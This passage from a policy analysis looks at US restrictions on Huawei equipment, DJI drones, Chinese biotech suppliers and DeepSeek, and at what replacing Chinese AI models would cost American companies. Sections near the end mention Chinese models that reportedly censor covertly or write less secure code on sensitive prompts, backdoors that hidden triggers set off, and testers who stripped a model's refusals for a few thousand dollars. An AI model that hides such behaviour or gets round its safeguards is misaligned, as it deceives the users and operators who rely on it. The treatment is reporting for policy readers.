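Owners protest strongly even though the proposal would let them keep flying their current drones, because grandfathering protects only the money they have already spent. By Fornaris's figures, it saves him from throwing away a drone worth at most $6,000, but if that drone wears out in three years, he will still have to pay an extra $14,000 for the next one. For a small business, the higher price of every later purchase can matter much more than the remaining value of its current equipment.

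Owners of old equipment also depend on its maker for repairs. DJI scheduled service for two of its older spray drones to end in November 2026, while the FCC was considering whether to bar the models that would replace them. Farmers can legally fly the old drones for as long as they work, but repairs will get harder.

Not all American manufacturers have acted like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. Skydio, DJI's main American rival, stands to gain from the ban but would not fully endorse it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. One possible reason is that police departments also buy American drones, and a manufacturer might not want to help raise its own customers' costs against their wishes.

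For users, the more worrying part of the proposal may be its timing. In December the FCC said its action did not affect sales of existing models, but within seven months it proposed ending sales of many of them. DJI called this a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. Users who planned around the December rules might have to plan again. A regulator can undo grandfathering in its own notice with a later decision, whereas Congress would have to pass another law to undo grandfathering in a statute.

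At the start of December 2026, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the rules as proposals. DJI was also fighting in court to get off a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reported that an appeals court ordered a lower court in August to reconsider DJI's place on that list. Winning the case would not take DJI's drones off the FCC's list.

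### Drug companies and the BIOSECURE Act

Many American drug companies pay Chinese contractors, the best known being WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, to research or manufacture their products. The BIOSECURE Act, first proposed in 2024, was meant to exclude such firms from federally funded work. It failed in that Congress, but President Trump signed a revised version on 18 December 2025 (Baker McKenzie 2026). The law bars federal agencies from hiring a company that would use equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract, but it does not restrict purely private work.

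The drug companies argued mainly that changing manufacturers would take a long time. In May 2024 their trade association, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, published a survey of 124 companies. It found that 79 percent had at least one contract with a Chinese or Chinese-owned manufacturer, and that switching could take up to eight years. The association had an interest in reporting a long period, but several years is believable because a drug company that moves production has to show regulators that the new factory makes the same drug.

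The enacted BIOSECURE Act is less strict than earlier drafts, which named five Chinese firms. The final text names none, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). It automatically covers companies on the Pentagon's list and directs the White House budget office to draw up a further list. Neither of the WuXi firms was subject to the restrictions when the act became law, according to Latham & Watkins.

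The ban also starts late. The budget office has a year to publish its list and another 180 days to write guidance. Officials then have a year to change the federal purchasing rules, and the ban on companies from the Pentagon's list takes effect 60 days after that. Morrison Foerster (2025) calculated that these steps take 970 days if everyone uses the full time, so that ban would start in August 2028.

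When the government adds a supplier to the new list, a drug company's existing contracts with that supplier can continue for five years after the purchasing rules change (Arnold & Porter, 2025). On the slowest timetable, the rules would change in June 2028 and a contract could run until June 2033. That is seven and a half years after the act became law, close to the eight years in the industry's survey. Contracts with suppliers already on the Pentagon's list do not get the five years.

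Another revision dealt with the ban's effect on drugs that had no connection to China. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and part of Medicare, the programme for older people, pay for a company's drugs only if the company has contracted to supply all its covered drugs to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The new ban might have forced the department to refuse that contract because one drug was made with a Chinese supplier's help. Akin's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* explains that the company could then have lost Medicaid and Medicare payments for everything it sells. The final act treats a company in this position as if it had signed the contract. Lawmakers could easily agree to this change because it protected both patients and drug companies and left the restriction on Chinese suppliers in place.

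### What users obtained

Users came away with different things in the three cases.

| | Huawei and ZTE equipment | Foreign drones | BIOSECURE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | All approved costs for small carriers, after a three-year shortfall | None from the FCC | None |
| Existing equipment or contracts | Carriers in the programme must remove it | Owners may keep using it | Five more years for contracts with suppliers listed later |
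| Delay | Deadline in May 2026, with extensions for most who missed it | 180 days' notice of the "military-grade" sales ban, if adopted | Up to 970 days before the ban starts |
| Narrower scope | Little | Exemptions for toys, cleared models and drones with enough American content | Federal work only, with a safeguard for Medicaid and Medicare payments |

Only the carriers got money, seemingly because only they had to remove working equipment. An order to scrap a working network imposes a large, visible cost on a known set of companies by a fixed date, and some rural customers would lose service if their carrier could not pay. Grandfathering avoids most of that cost, so there is much less to compensate. The government spends nothing, but the suspect equipment stays in use. A government that restricts something already in wide use therefore has to either fund its removal or accept the risk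 for years.

Not every concession was a response to lobbying. The FCC exempted toys because the Pentagon judged them harmless, and it might have done so even if no toy seller had asked. The link to lobbying is clearer for the BIOSECURE Act. Its first version failed, and Arnold & Porter describe the changes to it as responses to concerns that people had raised.

### Whether delay made removal dearer

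The House Homeland Security Committee, by contrast, argues that the government was warned early about Huawei and DJI but acted far too late, after the equipment had spread everywhere, so removing it took years and billions of dollars. On this view, the users' difficulties are a reason to ban the next product sooner.

The committee is right about the removal bill. Suppose carriers had installed 1,000 Huawei radios every year from 2012, and each radio lasted ten years. An order to remove them all would have covered 1,000 radios at the end of 2012 and 8,000 at the end of 2019. A ban on new purchases at the end of 2012, with full grandfathering, would have needed no removal programme, because the last radio would have worn out in 2022. The actual programme was less than half finished in the middle of 2026. Grandfathering is cheap and fairly quick when a government acts early, but it takes much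 longer to work once the product has spread.

However, the $5 billion does not account for the years of savings carriers had from buying cheaper Huawei equipment before they were told to remove it. Under an early ban, they would have paid more for each tower or built fewer of them, and some rural customers would have had worse service. The committee's foreword does not compare these savings with the cost of removal, so it does not establish that waiting was more expensive overall. It does show that waiting changed who paid, because the public funded the removal while the carriers kept the savings.

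A company that expects compensation has less reason to heed warnings before the next restriction, because it can buy the cheap product now and let the government pay to replace it later. Drone users have had no such help from the FCC. That may make other companies more careful, but it has also produced thousands of angry comments.

Delay after the decision can also weaken a ban. When the FCC ended sales of older telecoms equipment on its list in June 2026, it gave sellers only ten days from official publication, because it reasoned that a longer wait would encourage importers to rush more of the equipment into the country. A month later it proposed 180 days for "military-grade" drones, partly because so many more products were involved. By the agency's own reasoning, the longer notice would give importers more time to bring in the drones it wants to keep out.

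## Bans on DeepSeek in government

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and governments began banning it from official computers within two weeks. By October 2026 the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal civilian agencies all had orders to remove DeepSeek. Users barely fought these bans, whereas a proposal to stop sales of some foreign drones drew almost 3,800 objections.

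### The first bans

On 31 January 2025, Texas became the first American state to ban DeepSeek's app from state-owned devices, when Governor Greg Abbott prohibited it along with several other Chinese apps. New York and Virginia followed in the second week of February with bans that also covered state networks. These orders targeted the app and the hosted service, and were poorly suited to downloaded weights, because a copy on an agency's own server sends nothing to China.

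Federal agencies at first decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek. The Commerce Department, for example, confirmed in 2025 that it had done so (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). A Senate bill would have made every executive agency remove the DeepSeek app and any successor service developed by its parent, the Chinese investment fund High Flyer (Congress Docket, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*).

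Several other governments acted in the same few weeks, on different legal grounds.

| Place | What the measure restricted | Legal ground | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data, and so its app and hosted service | European Union data protection law | Open-ended |
| South Korea, general public | New downloads of the app | Privacy law | February to April 2025 |
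| South Korea, foreign, trade and defence ministries | Access from government computers | The ministries' own security measures | From February 2025 |
| Taiwan | Use by government agencies, public schools and operators of critical infrastructure | Government information-security rules | Open-ended |
| Australia | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal systems | A mandatory direction under the government's security framework | Open-ended |

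Italy's order and South Korea's suspension of downloads affected private users as well as officials. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend downloads, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores on 28 April 2025. But the ministries that had blocked DeepSeek were worried about leaks as well as data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and a new privacy policy does little to prevent leaks.

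A Chinese developer can fix a privacy violation more easily than it can change its nationality, so restrictions based on nationality are likely to last longer than those based on conduct. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek is consistent with this, though it is only one case.

### Rules for the Pentagon and civilian agencies

Section 1532 of the annual defence act, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI and bars contractors from using it, although the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research. The restriction on contractors applies while they are performing contracts for defence or intelligence agencies, according to Freshfields, a law firm. Another section requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1, a legislative news service.

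Published summaries differ on which other models section 1532 covers. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a general ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines the covered AI as that of DeepSeek and High Flyer, with a separate category for other companies. A contractor that uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, would need to know which summary is right.

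The civilian agencies came under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It created a council that investigates suppliers and recommends which ones to exclude. The Department of Homeland Security can issue exclusion orders for civilian agencies, and other officials can do so for defence and intelligence. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the first public use of this power, in September 2025, against Acronis, which makes backup software.

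DHS published its DeepSeek order on 20 October 2026, but had issued it months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the date on the order as 24 July, while Johnson dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. Agencies had to immediately stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. They could request an exception within 60 days if they had a "compelling justification", such as a threat to a critical function. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, and a supplier that first learned of the order in October would have been too late to ask its agency customer to request an exception.

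The order gives different reasons for distrusting the app, the hosted service and the model itself. It cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. It warns that the hosted service collects personal data and could send sensitive prompts to China, where the law gives the government broad access to company systems. It also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Only the last concern clearly applies to weights running on an American server, and the order raises it as a possibility.

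The order nevertheless appears to cover downloaded weights, because it extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A help-desk tool that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre would probably count. Read literally, the phrase might even include software that programmers wrote partly with DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that such products are hard to track.

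Congress was less strict when it restricted certain foreign computer chips. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) says that agencies will not have to remove chips already in their equipment, and can keep buying spare parts for equipment acquired before 23 December 2027. The DeepSeek order has no such exemption for existing use. Like the Huawei programme, it requires removal, but Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the order mentions no compensation.

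### Why so few users objected

Officials lose no money when they lose access to DeepSeek, which may partly explain why they have been quiet about the bans. It can't be the whole explanation, because public employees will defend a product they don't pay for if they would do their jobs worse without it. Sheriffs, for example, don't pay for police drones themselves, but they still asked the FCC for exemptions.

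The availability of substitutes explains more. A police department that gives up a Chinese thermal drone may have to pay three times as much for an American one, but an official who gives up DeepSeek can use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Millions of federal employees have used these chatbots under government-wide purchasing deals, according to FedScoop. Under some of the deals, an agency paid $1 or less for the first year. The deals came after the first bans, but American chatbots were already easy to get in January 2025.

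The first bans also came before officials had time to build much on the model. Texas acted 11 days after R1's release, whereas rural carriers had seven years between the first congressional warning about Huawei and the FCC's rule. This supports the House Homeland Security Committee's argument for acting early, at least where a good substitute exists. By the time DHS issued its order, some agencies had been blocking DeepSeek for over a year and probably had little left to remove.

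The order does not bind businesses or individuals outside government work, according to The Korea Times. A software company that had spent months adapting DeepSeek's weights could keep selling its product to everyone except the government. By Olson's reasoning, the companies with the most to lose from a general ban lost little from this one, so none had much reason to pay for a campaign against it.

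This explanation is hard to test with the government bans alone, because companies kept that freedom. If it is correct, there should be more resistance to rules that remove the freedom, such as the 2026 proposals to restrict all commercial use or a broad ban on use by contractors.

The lack of protest might also mean that few agencies used DeepSeek before the bans. Nobody outside government could object to the DHS order while it was unpublished.

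### Cotton's proposal for contractors

A ban that names one company does not cover its competitors. At least one US government website has run on a model from Alibaba, which the DHS order does not name. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a No Adversarial AI Act to close this gap. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the act would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems.

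In a letter of 29 July 2026 (*Cotton to Lutnick*), Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to extend the existing bans to more Chinese models and to support "a government-wide ban on contractor use". Cotton's main example was Cursor, an American company whose coding agent uses Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. He wrote that large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to build software for the Pentagon. He also warned that Microsoft, a major federal supplier, was considering DeepSeek for one of its products.

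Cotton argues that open weights may hide backdoors that audits cannot reliably rule out. He also says that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users. The signed copy of his letter, Cotton (2026), supports this with a page from Booz Allen, a government contractor that sells cybersecurity services. Cotton adds that a ban would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". The letter could therefore appeal to both groups in Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, those who support a regulation on principle and those who profit from it.

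Lutnick could not impose such a ban alone, because the Commerce Department does not write the government's general purchasing rules. How far the ban reached into private business would depend on what its authors meant by "use". It could apply to

- the products a contractor delivers to the government
- the tools it uses to do the government's work, as with the Pentagon's DeepSeek rule
- anything it uses anywhere in its business, as with part of the 2019 defence act's ban on Huawei equipment.

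Suppose a software company makes $4 million a year in profit from federal customers, and a Chinese model saves it $3 million a year on its private business. If the ban covers only what the company delivers to the government, it can maintain a separate federal version for, say, $1 million and keep the Chinese model for everyone else. If the ban covers the whole company, it has to give up either the $3 million saving or the $4 million profit, so it would drop the Chinese model. Its private customers would then get an American model even though no law applied to them. If its federal profit were only $2 million, a company-wide ban would lead it to stop selling to the government and keep the Chinese model.

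The rule can also affect companies that have never signed a federal contract. A defence contractor that must keep Chinese models out of its work has to ask its software suppliers what their products run on, and those suppliers have to ask their own suppliers. A company that makes a coding tool built on Kimi could lose the contractor's business.

The DHS order already works partly this way. The supply-chain council's regulations cover private systems only when an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor. The Acronis order barred contractors from supplying Acronis products to the agencies concerned under new or modified contracts, as Inside Government Contracts explains. All federal contracts issued after 4 December 2023 must include clauses that put such orders into effect, according to National Law Review.

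### What contractors asked for

Contractors have been silent on DeepSeek, but they have had some success in narrowing a different AI rule. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, drafted a contract clause on AI and received over 75 comments on it that summer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version GSA issued in the autumn. The clause now applies when the government buys AI. It generally does not apply to AI that contractors use internally, provided the government neither receives the tool nor has access to it, though a contracting officer can decide otherwise.

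This is much narrower than what Cotton had asked for two months earlier. GSA also limited the duties that contractors must pass on, which now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. A GSA spokesperson said the changes reflected feedback from industry. But the clause covers American AI as well as foreign AI, and several commenters had objected to its language on political bias, so the comments don't measure support for Chinese models.

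Contractors do not have to pass on the clause's foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception does not cover models with only published weights. DeepSeek does not publish its full training data, so its models would not qualify.

Nvidia, the American chip maker, had argued for a different test: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under that test, a Chinese model on a secure American server would face the same rules as an American one. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the chips that run open-weight models from any country. The test also addresses data leaks better than backdoors, which would remain in a model's weights wherever it ran.

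Large contractors had other priorities in the 2027 defence bill, which the House and Senate were still reconciling in October. The first request in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was to remove a limit on share buybacks by companies with Pentagon contracts. The letter also opposed giving the Pentagon broader rights to contractors' technical data. Either measure would probably matter more to most defence contractors than losing a cheap Chinese model.

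Contractors that wanted to defend Chinese models would also have to choose their lobbyists carefully. A new law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire lobbyists who also work for Chinese military companies, and Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that contractors are struggling to comply because the law defines lobbying broadly. If a Chinese AI developer is on the government's list of such companies, sharing a lobbying firm with it is risky for a defence contractor, even if both oppose the same ban.

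## What American companies use Chinese models for and what replacing them costs

The government bans left private companies free to build on Chinese models, and many have done so. How hard these companies would fight a wider ban depends on how much they use the models and how easily they could stop. Both are hard to measure, because a company that downloads a model's weights does not have to tell anyone.

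### Usage on OpenRouter

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from dozens of labs through one programming interface. It counts tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of the tokens in the first week and 78 percent in the last.

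Most of this open-weight use is of Chinese models. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 80 trillion of the Chinese total, so even a ban on DeepSeek alone would affect many users.

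Those figures cover customers worldwide. According to a CNBC investigation from early July, cited by Park in Forkast News, Chinese models processed 4.5 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, at least 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, and 46 percent in the highest week. Later that month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a Bloomberg figure of about 60 percent. A few weeks of growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so CNBC and Bloomberg probably counted American companies differently.

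OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Its data leave out model developers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves, according to Yicai Global. Many developers come to OpenRouter to compare prices, which probably makes cheap Chinese models look more popular than they are among American companies in general. But leaving out companies that run Chinese weights on their own servers could understate the use of those models.

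### Tokens, spending and downloads

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, still account for about 74 percent of spending on OpenRouter. If they handle 22 percent of the tokens, their tokens cost about ten times as much on average as those of open-weight models. Customers still pay the higher price for difficult work. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending on writing and changing software, more than twice the share of the second-place model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

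Token counts exaggerate how much companies rely on cheap models. AI agents work through a task in many steps and resend the same files and instructions to the model at each step. In October, input made up 99 percent of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter.

Spending can understate how much companies use a model. A company that runs downloaded weights pays for servers and electricity but may pay the model's developer nothing, in which case its use doesn't appear in the developer's sales.

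Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because a download counts the same whether a company tests the model for an afternoon and deletes it or uses it to serve millions of customers. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises the House committees' November report. An earlier study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which runs the repository, attributed 17 percent of downloads to new Chinese models and 15.8 percent to American developers, according to VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025).

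### The claim about 80 percent of startups

About 16 to 24 percent of American AI startups build on Chinese models, based on estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He put the share of startups that use open models at 20 to 30 percent, and said 80 percent of those use Chinese ones. People often apply the 80 percent to all American AI startups. The Economist quoted Casado's figure in 2025, and VC Cafe applied it to AI startups pitching to the firm in general. Casado later explained that he meant only startups that used open models.

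Even the corrected figure is one investor's impression of the companies that came to one firm. It is also more than a year old, and the OpenRouter data suggest that the true share has risen a lot since. The figure doesn't measure how much each startup uses the model, so a company that tries Qwen for one feature counts the same as one whose whole product runs on it.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

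The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China examined three companies in more detail. All three had attracted attention before the committees approached them: Airbnb's chief executive had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", DoorDash's co-founder had posted about using Kimi, and an outside developer had found Kimi inside Cursor. The chairmen describe the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and companies that use Chinese models less publicly may use them differently.

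Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Chinese models more widely. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Those minimums add up to only $125,000, but the actual total could be far higher. According to Eastern Mirror, DoorDash's code review system sends difficult tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. The company said this arrangement worked better and cost less than its previous one.

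DoorDash also gave the committees the best available evidence on how long switching takes. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company could need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had a reason to give a low estimate because the committees were worried about dependence, while a company arguing against a ban would have a reason to give a high one.

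Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them. A ban on using Chinese models would therefore cost Alibaba and Moonshot little immediate revenue from these two companies, and American companies would bear almost all of the burden.

Anysphere depends on a Chinese model much more than the other two. It trained Composer 2, the flagship model in its coding tool Cursor, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. More than a million people used Cursor every day when Composer 2 came out in March 2026, and the model nearly matched the best available at one-eighth of the price, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). To replace Kimi, Anysphere would have to repeat its own training on a different base model and check that the result was as good. On Olson's theory, a loss like this might lead one company to pay for a campaign alone.

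### What a replacement would cost

If a Chinese model is cheaper than its American replacement by a fraction d, then work that costs S on the Chinese model will cost

S / (1 − d)

on the American one. At a 60 percent discount, $1 million of use becomes $2.5 million. At 80 percent it becomes $5 million. Park puts the discount on Chinese open models at 60 to 90 percent of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI prices, and at 90 percent the bill would reach $10 million.

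List prices differ by even larger multiples. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable, $15 on Kimi K3, $4.40 on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai and $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). Moving from DeepSeek to Fable would multiply the bill for output by about 57. But routine tasks, such as summarising a call about a late refund, don't require Fable. Mozilla's chief technology officer compared using the most advanced models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

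A realistic estimate has to use the cheapest American model that can do the same work. The table is based on a guess that an American open-weight model costs 25 percent more to run than the Chinese one.

| What replaces $1 million a year of Chinese model use | New annual bill | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model, where the Chinese one was 80% cheaper | $5 million | $4 million |
| A closed model, where the Chinese one was 60% cheaper | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
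| An American open-weight model for 90% of the work, and a closed model at five times the Chinese price for the rest | $1.625 million | $625,000 |
| An American open-weight model for everything | $1.25 million | $250,000 |

The company also has to pay for the engineering work of switching. If four engineers who each cost $300,000 a year spend six months on it, the company pays $600,000 once. That is small compared with the higher bills for a closed replacement, but more than two years of the extra running costs for an open-weight one. A long enough transition period could therefore remove much of the company's objection if it switches to an open-weight model.

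Switching models might cost Airbnb quite little. If each of its 80,000 daily exchanges uses 10,000 tokens and each of its 250,000 daily summaries uses 5,000, the company needs about 750 billion tokens a year. Customers who used OpenRouter without agents paid an average of $0.41 per million tokens in early November. At that price, Airbnb's use would cost about $300,000 a year, and a replacement five times as expensive would add about $1.2 million. The token counts are assumptions, but even if they are several times too low, the added cost would be very small for a company of Airbnb's size.

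### American open-weight models

The chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance companies want. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. In August, Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) also found that open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lagged behind Chinese ones in coding, agent tasks and general intelligence tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make money by selling access to their models, so they have a reason to keep their best weights private.

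Some customers nevertheless find American open-weight models good enough. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most used models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, though it accounted for less than 5 percent of the tokens.

Price should be a smaller obstacle to replacing Chinese models than quality. Fortune points out that electricity is cheaper in China than in much of the United States, which helps Chinese companies that host their own models. Cheaper Chinese electricity doesn't explain Airbnb's savings, because Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers and pays American power prices. An American open-weight model of similar size and design would cost about the same to run on those servers, and its weights would also be free.

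Switching to a weaker model could cost more than paying a higher price. If a weaker model made Airbnb pass one more exchange in a hundred to a human agent, at $5 each, the 800 extra exchanges a day would cost $4,000, or about $1.5 million a year. The fivefold price increase in the earlier example would add $1.2 million.

A replacement only needs to match the model a company is using, which may be several versions old. DoorDash found Kimi K2.6 good enough for routine code review, so an American model could replace it there without matching Kimi K3.1 Pro. The longer the transition period, the more likely such a model will exist before the ban starts. Cursor is less able to wait, because its customers compare it with the best coding tools on sale.

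### Distillation and the September advisory

The committees raise several security concerns, not all of which support limits on American users. One is how Chinese developers made their models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory on *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had done this to American models on an industrial scale, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The House Homeland Security Committee says the developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

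American developers have a grievance similar to the chip makers' complaint about dumping in 1985, because they paid for research that their competitors could copy cheaply. But copying doesn't make Qwen any more dangerous for Airbnb's guests. To punish copying, a government could pursue the developers who did it or the fraudulent accounts, although a ban on commercial use would also reduce the reward for it.

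### Hidden behaviour

In their April letter to Airbnb, the committees cited an earlier finding that DeepSeek's models "covertly censor and manipulate information" (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). Such behavior would matter a great deal in a news app or a school, but much less in a tool that answers questions about cancelled bookings.

Insecure code is a more practical worry. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Senator Cotton's letter cites work by Booz Allen, which ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, according to Enterprise DNA, a business advice site. Weaker security on certain prompts could be deliberate or an accidental result of training a model to avoid certain subjects, but the software is equally vulnerable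 either way.

A company can scan code for known flaws regardless of which model wrote it. Tests are much less useful for finding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger, because testers would have to guess the trigger. The chairmen say that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. That is a reason to keep these models away from power grids and weapons, where even a small chance of sabotage matters, but a weaker reason to ban them from restaurant recommendations. The chairmen did not ask for such a ban, and their recommended limits cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

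### Cyberattacks

The strongest evidence that Chinese models are dangerous comes from what attackers can do with them. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests AI models, said Zhipu's model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model released so far.

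Zhipu had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused about 95 percent of them. Testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. Attackers have already used Chinese models. Public reports said that the hacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October had used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

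But none of this depends on whether DoorDash uses Kimi. A criminal can download Zhipu's weights even if American law bans their commercial use, and a ban might hinder defenders who want to test their systems against the same model. A ban could help indirectly if lower demand led Chinese developers to publish fewer models, but that effect would be uncertain and slow because they also publish for customers in China and elsewhere.

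### Long-term dependence

The last concern is that Chinese developers will raise prices or withhold models once American companies rely on them. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes how Chinese labs sell models at a loss to attract customers to their parent companies' cloud services. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that China is moving towards a system in which developers freely release basic models, officials review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive stay inside the country.

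Companies would keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they risk losing the next version, and their products may then fall behind those of competitors with better models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also raises the concern that American developers could lose the ability to set technical standards if most of the world builds on Chinese models.

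It is hard to argue both that American companies are dangerously dependent on Chinese models and that a ban would be cheap. If DoorDash can replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, it could do so just as quickly if China cut off new ones, so it is not very dependent. If replacement is slow and expensive, dependence is a real danger, but a ban would impose that cost now to avoid a possible cost later. Users who oppose a ban, in turn, can't easily claim both that switching would ruin them and that they face no risk from a Chinese cutoff.

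Both sides could avoid the contradiction by arguing that switching may be cheap today but expensive in five years, once companies have built much more around these models. The chairmen hold this view, and the Huawei case supports it. But unlike radio towers, AI models are something companies replace often anyway. About 1.8 new models a day appeared on OpenRouter in 2026.

### Which risks remain on American servers

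Where the model runs makes a large difference to some of these risks and none to others.

| Risk | Hosted by the developer in China | Downloaded and run on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government obtains user data | Yes | Much smaller, unless the software around the model leaks it |
| The developer cuts off access | Yes | Only to later versions |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, though further training may reduce them |
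| Insecure code or a hidden backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use the same model for attacks | Yes | Yes, whether or not American companies use it |

The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. The remaining risk depends on what a company lets a model do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead its readers, but an agent that can change code and run commands can do more damage before anyone notices.

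Companies may underestimate the risk because they would not bear all of it. If a flaw in code written by Cursor lets hackers into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. "Always" is too strong, but rural carriers had the same incentive when they bought Huawei radios.

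### Whether a ban would kill startups

If 16 to 24 percent of startups used Chinese models in 2025, a general ban could well force hundreds of them to switch. Some opponents say it would put hundreds out of business, but a startup that reaches Kimi through OpenRouter can choose another model without rewriting its app, as Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* notes. It would still have to test the new model and adjust its instructions, which might take days or weeks for a simple product.

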